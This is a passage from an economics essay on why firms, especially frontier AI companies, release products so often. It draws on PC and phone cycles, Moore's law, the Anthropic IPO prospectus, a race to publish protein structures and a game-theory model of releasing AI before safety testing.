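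According to *Beating the Clock* (1999), the life cycle of a PC model had shrunk to about three months by 1999. Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Computer, said in 1998 that the cost of materials was falling by 50 per cent a year. At that rate, parts lose about 6 per cent of their value in a month, so a PC maker had good reason to use them quickly. Costs were falling partly because suppliers faced more competition, including from newcomers selling clones of Intel's Pentium processor.

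Phones have a slower and more regular cycle. From 2011 to 2025, Apple launched new iPhones every autumn, in time for Christmas. Few owners buy one every year, but if people keep a phone for three years, about a third of them are ready for a new one each autumn. They compare the new model with their three-year-old phone, so it can sell well even if it is only slightly better than last year's. Customers also know the schedule and can wait for the next launch, so a company that skipped a year would disappoint those who had waited.

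A chip maker cannot keep to a timetable by itself, because other firms have to supply the machines and materials for each new generation of chips. The industry built its timetable on Moore's law, which began as a forecast by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. As Mollick (2006) recounts, Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and ten years later he changed this to about every two years. Many publications have instead described chip performance as doubling every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase, whereas doubling every two years gives a 32-fold one.

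Moore and his colleagues turned this loose forecast into a schedule. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) explains that Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international technology roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation. Equipment makers could then invest in the next generation with some confidence that chip makers would be ready to buy it, and chip makers could expect the equipment to be available. Intel (1998) attributed some of the industry's manufacturing difficulties directly to adherence to Moore's law.

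Through the roadmaps, rivals openly agreed on a pace, although they used the agreement to keep it fast. The shared timetable probably also made it harder for any one chip maker to slow down, because its rivals could buy the new machines on schedule even if it was not ready to use them.

### Running to stay in place

A firm that is losing customers looks for ways to improve. When it finds one, its rivals lose customers and start looking too, until they catch up and the first firm has to begin again. Organization researchers compare this to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Evolutionary biologists had already used the image for species that keep adapting to one another.

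Suppose two firms share £200 million of yearly revenue in proportion to the quality of their products, and improving a product by 20 per cent costs £8 million. If the products are equally good, each firm receives £100 million. If only one firm improves its product, it receives about £109 million and its rival about £91 million. Whatever its rival does, a firm gains about £9 million in revenue by improving, which is more than the £8 million cost. Both firms therefore improve, but each still receives £100 million and is £8 million worse off, and they face the same choice the next year.

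For the firms this is a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers get a better product every year. The example assumes that total revenue is fixed. If better products attracted new customers, both firms could gain.

Barnett's *The Red Queen among Organizations* argues that this process makes the survivors stronger, because weaker competitors either fail or learn. But the benefit is limited to the markets where they have competed. Managers may take past success as a sign that they will do well elsewhere, when their firm has adapted to only one kind of competition. Like the patent models, the theory is hard to test.

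### Announcing a product before it is ready

A firm that cannot launch first may still be able to stop customers from buying a rival's product by announcing its own early. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies goods that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones, such as computer operating systems. The installed base of an old product can keep out a better one, because the first people to switch suffer most from incompatibility. An early announcement can persuade some people to wait for the new product, so the old installed base grows more slowly and the new product has more customers when it arrives.

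Suppose a clinic would gain £10,000 a year from a records system it can buy now, and £13,000 a year from one that another supplier promises for next year. Over five years, the system on sale is worth £50,000 and the promised one £52,000, so the clinic waits if it believes the promise. If the new system comes a year late, it is worth only £39,000. The clinic should wait only if it thinks the chance of on-time delivery is above about 85 per cent. This gives the supplier a reason to announce a date it doesn't expect to meet, at least until customers stop believing it.

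Announcing a new product early can hurt sales of a firm's existing one. In a well-known story, the computer maker Osborne lost sales of its existing machine in 1983 after customers heard about its successor. The company went bankrupt that year, though people still dispute how much the announcement contributed. A firm with little to sell risks less by announcing early, but once it has publicly named a date, it may feel pressure to release the product before it is finished.

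### What a firm would do without rivals

A sole supplier of durable goods would still have to persuade its existing customers to buy again, as the simulation of Intel without AMD shows. Replacing a product that still sells is therefore not good evidence that a firm is in a race with rivals. A sole supplier would still have a reason to wait, because a new product would take sales from the old one, and it would wait more often with no rival to take its customers. Regular release intervals would still help with staffing and suppliers, but the firm could choose a length that suited its engineers. It would not have to match rivals' improvements, and it would seldom announce products early, because customers would put off buying its own current product.

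A sole supplier's need for repeat sales also depends on how it charges customers. A firm that sells a camera outright earns nothing more from the owner until it offers something better. A firm that charges by the month or by use, as AI companies mostly do, keeps earning from its existing product, so without rivals it would have less reason to release a new one quickly.

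## Why do AI companies release so often, and what does a lead earn them?

Once an AI company has rivals, charging by use makes its income less secure, because a customer who finds a better model elsewhere can send the next piece of work there. Replacing a model is also easier than replacing a camera, because the company puts the new version on its servers and has no factory to retool or old stock to write off. Frequent releases are therefore unsurprising, but they have become more frequent than either fact alone would explain.

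### How long a model stays on top

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then has been a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

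A change of lead may not mean much, though, because the steps are small. These are Epoch's scores for OpenAI's main models over about eight months:

| Model | Release | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.8 | 147.2–156.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
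| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |

OpenAI released a model about every seven weeks, and one scored no higher than its predecessor. It took five releases for a new model's range to stop overlapping with GPT-5's. Some errors in the index probably affect all models alike, so the order of two models may be more reliable than their ranges suggest. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were only 0.3 points apart, and each had a range more than ten points wide, so some of the 17 changes of lead may be noise.

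OpenAI could have delivered the same progress in a single launch in April. A company can release more often without progressing faster, by dividing the same progress into more launches. Anthropic divided its progress similarly, releasing new versions of its Opus model about nine weeks apart between November 2025 and May 2026.

The pace was no slower in the autumn of 2026. The main launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from OpenAI's list of its own releases and from news coverage, were as follows:

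| Date | Company | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organisations |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 7 October | OpenAI | GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users |
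| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected cybersecurity defenders |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for developers, businesses and some consumers |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

That is about one launch a week, although several were cheaper variants or wider access to a model the company had already announced. The last launch consisted of two models, one for professional work and one for everyday work, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*.

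Who is ahead also depends on the test. Anthropic's new model, Fable 5.2, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 9 November. But on a test of professional tasks that OpenAI chose to report, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the September version of Astra by 5.2 points and Fable 5.2 by 5.5, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. Fable 5.2 therefore scored 0.3 points below even the September version of Astra on that test.

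Chinese companies also release often. The broadcaster NDTV cites the newspaper Nikkei's count of 16 models from 10 leading Chinese companies in September 2026, and says the main American companies launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants that month. The two counts may define a model differently, so they are weak evidence of which country releases more.

### Customers who can leave

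On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus gives an unusually detailed account of how a frontier AI company earns its money. The figures are the company's own, however, and companies fill such documents with warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Many have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, and the five largest bring in about a quarter of revenue, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Meta, a large customer, develops its own models and has been trying to use Anthropic's less, according to earlier Reuters reporting cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic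 raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue. But that share would be high even if the new versions attracted no new customers, because when a company updates its main model every nine weeks, nearly everything its customers use is less than six months old.

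A better test is whether sales suffer when a company's models are weak. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $6.8 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only $5.4 billion from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to models that users disliked and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. But Astra came out in the last month of the third quarter, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. Anthropic also said customers wanted more computing power than it could supply.

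Anthropic's revenue growth did not obviously speed up after it released a better model. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and thezvi thought it clearly the best model available. In October, Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose 14 per cent, from $71 billion to $81 billion. Three such months would give growth of about 48 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the disappointing third quarter. One month is too little to settle whether better models speed up revenue growth.

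Other evidence suggests that customers do adopt new models quickly. In September, Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, and Claude Fable for about 8 per cent, according to data that Reuters cited. Astra had been available for less than a month. Many of its users may have switched from an older OpenAI model rather than from Claude, but a company that was slow to release would still have risked losing customers.

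A rival's launch can also change what a company works on. During its "code red" of December 2025, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and its Pulse assistant, and asked staff to work temporarily on improving ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. This is better evidence of racing than a launch date, because OpenAI set aside other projects to respond.

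### Falling prices and fixed bills

Even a company that keeps its customers earns less from an ageing model. According to figures from the investment research firm Morningstar, cited by Yeni Şafak, the average price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. It fell by about 15 per cent a month, more than twice as fast as the parts in Michael Dell's PCs lost value in the 1990s. If the models improved over that period, the price of a fixed level of ability fell even faster.

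Part of this fall comes from companies undercutting their own products. On 29 September, 26 days after the first customers got GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. A firm without rivals would have little reason to undercut its most expensive product, but the launch makes sense if a rival would otherwise have done so within weeks. Similarly, the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model launches a new product so that a newcomer can't.

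Lower prices need not reduce revenue. OpenAI told investors that its price cuts had increased usage, and Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argued that even a 90 per cent cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. A new model often makes a price cut affordable for the company. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40 per cent less than Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, without reducing the company's profit margins. Some releases that look like a race to build more capable models are therefore ordinary price competition.

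Anthropic has booked computing capacity years in advance, and published totals of its commitments range from $417 billion to nearly $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains why the totals differ. Reuters' estimate of $518 billion over ten years came from an earlier draft of the prospectus, and Anthropic would owe about 80 per cent of that whether or not it used the capacity. A later estimate of $807 billion combines deals with different terms and includes some spending that is only potential.

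From December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, or 46 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. Anthropic can end the deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but many of its other deals don't allow this.

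AI companies' spending on computing capacity affects when they release models, even though fixed costs in theory should not. An hour of capacity that nobody uses is lost, like an empty seat on an aeroplane. Once Anthropic has paid for its machines, serving another customer costs it very little, so each extra sale is nearly all gain. A new model that fills idle machines a month earlier earns the company an extra month of that gain.

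But Anthropic had few idle machines in the first half of 2026, and a company that can't serve all its customers gains less by attracting more. It was also far from running out of money, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it had sold any shares to the public. So the pressure from computing bills is mostly a prediction about 2027 and later, when more of the capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, well above October's annualized revenue.

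### Selling shares and winning prizes

Companies can cover the gap by selling shares, and investors care about who is ahead. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had announced. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and raised $81.3 billion, including from shares its founders sold. Another $26 billion came from private investors. The shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested roughly $1.5 billion before the IPO, said he expected most of the value in AI to go "to whoever is at the frontier".

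If many investors think this way, a small lead can add more to a company's stock market value than to its sales. After Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known, thezvi estimated from prediction markets that the company's value had fallen by about 4 per cent, or $60 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Investors were reacting to sales, not to a model, but the fall suggests how much could depend on looking like the leader in the weeks before a listing.

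Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 nine days before it set its share price, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 the day before. With about one launch a week, some were bound to fall close to the listing, so the timing could be a coincidence. The wider stock market probably affected Anthropic's valuation more than the launches did. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November.

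OpenAI is in less of a hurry to go public. In June it announced that it had filed confidential papers but had not decided on timing, and that some of its plans would be easier as a private company (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*). Altman reportedly refused to go public for less than $1 trillion (The Decoder, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*). By 1 December, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September and found too little interest (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

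Private fundraising creates deadlines too. In October, sources told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing and was telling them that growth had accelerated since the launch of Astra. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at $50 billion, though Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. Given this gap, and because OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, figures for the company deserve some caution.

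A stock market listing could in principle make a company less hurried, because it raises enough cash to last for years. But the company would also have to report results every quarter, which would make a missed release more visible. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders could not force the company to release faster, although they could sell their shares.

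Companies also compete for prestige, sometimes on work that no customer is waiting for. In September, OpenAI researchers set an unreleased model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes their excitement when they believed the model had succeeded. Prestige probably helps with recruitment, since researchers like to work where the most interesting results are, but speed can also drive people away. The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that it and its competitors were building something that could destroy humanity.

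### What being first is worth

None of this shows that a lead is worth having for long. Suppose a new model wins customers who would spend $8.1 billion a year, a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. If *c* is the rate at which these customers leave and *r* is the discount rate, their spending is worth

$8.1 billion / (*c* + *r*)

in today's money. With *r* at 0.05 a year, as before, the result depends almost entirely on how long the customers stay:

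| Average stay | *c* per year | Value of the extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 7.4 | $1.1 billion |
| One year | 1.0 | $7.7 billion |
| Five years | 0.2 | $32 billion |

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, customers who leave when the next model takes the lead would contribute about $0.7 billion, enough to pay for roughly three weeks of computing power for training, research and internal work at the rate Anthropic used it in the first half of 2026. If the same customers stayed for five years, they would pay for almost two years of that computing power.

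For every $100 that customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after subtracting those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This growth shows that customers found more uses for AI, but it is weak evidence that they would stay loyal if Claude fell behind. Spending on AI was growing very fast everywhere, so a customer could have multiplied its spending on Claude by nine while spending even more on OpenAI's models.

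The market for coding tools suggests that a latecomer can catch up quickly. OpenAI built up its coding product, Codex, to compete with Anthropic's popular Claude Code. By June 2026, according to an executive at an OpenAI subsidiary, Codex had more than four million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier.

Consumers seem to be more loyal. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. ChatGPT came out a few months before Claude and never lost its lead among consumers, even as the top place on the capabilities index kept changing. Most people have little reason to compare models on difficult tasks, and they may already have years of conversations in one app. ChatGPT benefited from opening the market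 in 2022, but leading an index for another seven weeks would not bring the same benefit.

More users also give a company more data for improving its models, but this advantage hasn't been decisive. OpenAI has about 900 million ChatGPT users and hasn't pulled away from Anthropic. Perhaps corrections from a few thousand programmers are more useful than recipe requests from millions of people, in which case Anthropic has plenty of useful data too.

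Network effects, the benefits a user gets from other people using the same product, are weaker for AI models than in the markets Farrell and Saloner studied. A programmer using Claude gains little when another programmer starts using it, and both can read code that GPT-6 wrote. Companies build tools and working habits around a particular model, which makes switching a nuisance, but a company can switch without persuading everyone else to switch at the same time.

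A leader also competes with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that from January 2026 the best open models were on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed models. Their institute's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, so open models were not closing the gap. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two estimates don't conflict, because they cover different periods and sets of models.

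Distillation may be one reason the gap is so short. A developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It benefits from the rival's research without repeating the experiments. NDTV reports that American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this, but the accusation comes without figures. Chinese developers also do their own research, and it is hard to tell how much longer the gap would be without distillation.

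OpenAI and Anthropic each release two new versions about every four months. A company that skipped both would be no better than models that customers can run themselves or buy cheaply. The Chinese company Moonshot, for instance, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Vercel's developers may not be typical, but they evidently pay far more for a model near the frontier than for one that is somewhat worse.

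When selling to business customers, a company that releases first seems to gain a few weeks or months of extra sales, while being four months late seems to cost it much more. This is enough to keep every company releasing quickly, even if none expects to win the market, though a company has little to gain from beating its rivals by a week.

### Racing without releasing

This estimate of a lead's value leaves out the possibility that a company could use its best model to build a better one, which it could do without selling the model. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown of that share, so outsiders cannot tell how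 much of it goes to using Claude to develop its successor.

According to thezvi, the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus centers on "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly available model to reach the "High" level on OpenAI's own scale for speeding up AI research. Both companies have an interest in impressing investors with these claims.

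How much a lead could grow depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. Suppose company A is seven weeks ahead of B, and its newest model makes its research 10 per cent faster than B's. By the time B has a model as good, A has done 7.7 weeks of work at B's pace, so its lead has grown by five days. If the model doubled A's speed, the lead would grow to 14 weeks, and to 28 weeks if the next model did the same. A lucky discovery by B could easily wipe out the five-day gain, but with a 100 per cent speed-up B might never catch up, and being first would be worth far more than any sales.

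The lead changed often up to June 2026, which suggests that no company had reached the second situation by then. However, the index mostly compares released models, which may not be the companies' best. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, so for most of the time that o1 topped the index, OpenAI already had a better model.

Releasing a model brings in money and shows a company how the model performs in real use, but it also gives rivals a chance to train their own models on its outputs, which is known as distillation. If a company gains most from using its best model to speed up its own research, it may prefer to keep that model private for longer and sell a weaker one. Fewer releases could then mean that companies were still racing, but with models they used only internally.

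## When does rushing a release make the product worse?

A company that releases a model early has less time to improve it beforehand. Each extra month of work usually improves the model less than the month before, because testers find the obvious faults first.

### How long to keep working

Suppose the quality of a product after *m* months of work is

*Q*(*m*) = 1 − e^(−*m*/6)

where 1 would be a perfect product. Three months of work gives a quality of 0.39, six months 0.63 and twelve months 0.86. A rival may finish first, with a hazard rate of *h* per month, and the firm then gets nothing. The chance that the rival has not finished by month *m* is e^(−*hm*), so a release in that month is worth e^(−*hm*)*Q*(*m*) on average.

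It pays to keep working as long as quality is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the risk of losing everything. After three months quality is growing by about 26 per cent a month, and after nine months by only about 5 per cent. The firm should stop when this growth rate has fallen to *h*, which happens at

*m* = 6 ln(1 + 1/(6*h*))

Quality at release is then 1/(1 + 6*h*).

| Rival's hazard rate per month | Months of work | Quality at release | Chance of finishing first |
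|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.2 | 0.94 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 0.77 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 5.9 | 0.63 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 48% |

If the rival's hazard rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the firm works less than half as long and its product is about 40% worse. The firm is also less likely to finish first, even though it hurries.

As in a patent race, a rival hurries the firm less if the loser keeps a share *s* of the prize. Suppose that each firm releases on its planned date whatever its rival does. Without some cost of delay, a firm might now work forever, so let the prize also lose value at a discount rate *r* of 5 per cent a year. A release is then worth

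e^(−*rm*)*Q*(*m*)[*s* + (1 − *s*)e^(−*hm*)]

With *h* at 0.20, a firm that would keep a fifth of the prize if it came second works for 5.2 months and reaches a quality of 0.58. One that would keep half works for about 17 months, not far short of the 22 it would take with no rival, and reaches 0.94. The rival will finish in five months on average whatever the firm does, so a firm that would still earn enough from second place does better to keep improving its product.

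### A race to publish protein structures

This trade-off is hard to observe in companies, which rarely reveal how long they worked on a product and seldom have a neutral measure of its quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found both kinds of information in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. It then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Journals require this before they publish, and the archive keeps each deposit hidden until around publication.

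In Hill and Stein's model, scientists put more effort into starting projects that promise more recognition. These projects therefore attract more rivals, and each team spends less time on them. The model predicts that the most important work will be of the lowest quality.

The archive checks every structure by computer, so researchers can't exaggerate a structure's quality. Hill and Stein combined three measures into a quality index: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it, and how many of the molecule's bond angles are implausible. They measured a project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it within three years. The prediction used only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a project as part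 of a race if a second team had deposited a very similar structure before the first team's became public.

Hill and Stein used a main sample of 20,434 structures to compare projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, took about two and a half months less between X-ray experiment and deposit, and scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. Much of the quality gap remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins were not the main cause.

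Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams assigned to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, against more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, but ordinary teams did worse than structural-genomics groups on promising ones. After subtracting the pattern among the structural-genomics groups, Hill and Stein attribute a quality loss of 0.4 standard deviations and a saving of over four months to competition.

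The structural-genomics groups were about a year faster overall, largely because they seldom wrote a paper to go with the structure. Working quickly therefore need not lower quality. The damage seems to come from skipping work that improves the structure itself. The measured time starts only once a team has taken its crystals to be X-rayed, so it excludes the time spent growing them, which is often longer.

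In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on it said they would finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17. The first group's score for planned checks was 3.4 per cent lower. A survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences gave broadly similar results. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and fewer than a tenth of those contacted replied. But random assignment rules out harder projects as an explanation for the difference between the two groups.

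A rough structure can still show what a protein does, but drug designers need more precision. About 35 per cent of the ordinary teams' structures were too coarse by one published guideline for drug design. Later teams often deposited better versions, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. In one of their examples, a scientist who could produce a good structure in a year rushes out a poor one in six months. Another scientist then needs a full year to produce the good one, so the two spend a year and a half in total on a structure the first could have produced in a year.

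Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming a typical structure costs $120,000. That would pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 structures, compared with the nearly 150,000 in the archive at the end of their sample. Allowing for uncertainty about the cost of a structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Some of this spending on duplicated work may have been worthwhile, because other scientists could use the rough structures in the meantime.

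The pressure to publish first is weaker than scientists think. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) studied 1,611 races in which both teams had deposited their work before either result came out. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 per cent of the pair's total, whereas in a winner-take-all race it would have received none. The 915 structural biologists surveyed for the study expected the losing paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 25 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent.

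In the earlier example with *h* at 0.20, a scientist who knew that the loser kept 79 per cent of the reward would work for about 21 months. One who believed that the loser kept only 41 per cent would stop after 11 months, and quality would fall from 0.97 to 0.84. Overestimating the loss from being beaten could therefore explain a good deal of rushing. The comparison is not exact, because the 79 per cent figure applies to teams that had already finished. A team beaten at an earlier stage may lose more or have time to change its project.

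### Releasing AI before testing it

In these examples, quality rises steadily with work. A dangerous fault is different, because a product either has one or doesn't, and tests may miss it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two AI companies that must decide when to release a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing and release in the second if the tests find nothing. The tests never raise a false alarm but can miss a real fault, whereas a release always reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product first has a first-mover advantage, because it keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

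To see how this works, suppose a safe product earns a sole seller £100 million per period, and an unsafe one costs it £450 million in compensation. Each product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and tests catch every fault. Releasing an untested product then loses £10 million on average in the first period (80 − 90). If both firms release at once, they split the market and the liability. Each firm's expected profit over the two periods is as follows:

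| £ million | Both test first | One releases, one tests | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps 60% of the market | 48 each | 44 for the first, 42 for the second | 43 each |
| First firm keeps 75% of the market | 48 each | 54 for the first, 32 for the second | 43 each |

If the first firm to release gets a 75 per cent share, each firm earns more by releasing, whether its rival waits (54 against 48) or releases (43 against 32). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release and earn 43 when they could have earned 48 by waiting.

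With a 60 per cent share, the game is an assurance game. A firm that expects its rival to test will also test, because testing yields 48 and releasing yields 44. If it expects its rival to release, it will release, because releasing yields 43, slightly more than the 42 from testing. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. A firm risks less by releasing alongside a rival than by releasing alone, because each firm then has only half the market and so only half the expected loss from an untested product.

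When tests are good, firms are more likely to release prematurely if their products share faults. Suppose the first firm keeps 65 per cent of the market. It gains from being early only if both products are safe, because otherwise there is no rival to share the market with in the second period. If faults are independent, the chance that both are safe is 64 per cent, and the extra 15 per cent of the market is worth £9.6 million on average, just below the expected loss of £10 million. If the products share all their faults, the chance rises to 80 per cent and the gain to £12 million, so each firm releases early whatever it expects its rival to do. Choi and colleagues think shared faults are likely in AI because developers use similar methods and build many products on a few underlying models.

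When tests are poor, shared faults can have the opposite effect, because a firm can learn about its own product from what happens to its rival's. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that both products have the same fault, each firm's tests would find it three times out of four, and the first firm keeps 60 per cent. If the rival releases, waiting is worth £30 million and releasing about £19 million. If the rival waits, waiting is worth about £13 million and releasing £7.5 million. So each firm waits for the other to find the fault, and they earn about £26 million between them. If just one had released, they would have earned £37.5 million between them, with £30 million of it going to the firm that waited. Outsiders may welcome the delay if the possible harm is large.

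As the probability of a fault increases, firms in the model tend to shift from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, neither firm releases in the first period, which would also maximize their joint profit. Better tests have mixed effects because they make testing first more attractive but leave less to learn from a rival.

A firm can have reason to release too early even without rivals. If the firm in the first example had to pay £100 million in compensation instead of £450 million, an untested release would earn £60 million on average in the first period. Even a monopolist would then release at once, though the harm to everyone else might be just as great as before.

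The model is purely theoretical, and it is unclear which of its cases describes the AI industry. Business customers seem to switch AI models quickly, which suggests a small first-mover advantage and makes the fear of missing out more plausible than an outright prisoner's dilemma. A bigger limitation is the model's assumption that withdrawing a product stops all further harm and that every serious fault appears within one period. A firm would learn little from a rival's clean record if faults took years to appear, and a firm that released early but could not withdraw its product would learn of the danger too late to avoid it.

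### Selling first and fixing later

Software is the usual example of a product that a firm can repair after selling it. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) model a firm that chooses when to release a program with bugs and how much to spend on fixing them later. Patching a program costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, because sending out another copy of the patch costs almost nothing. A car maker that finds a fault, by contrast, has to pay a mechanic to repair each car.

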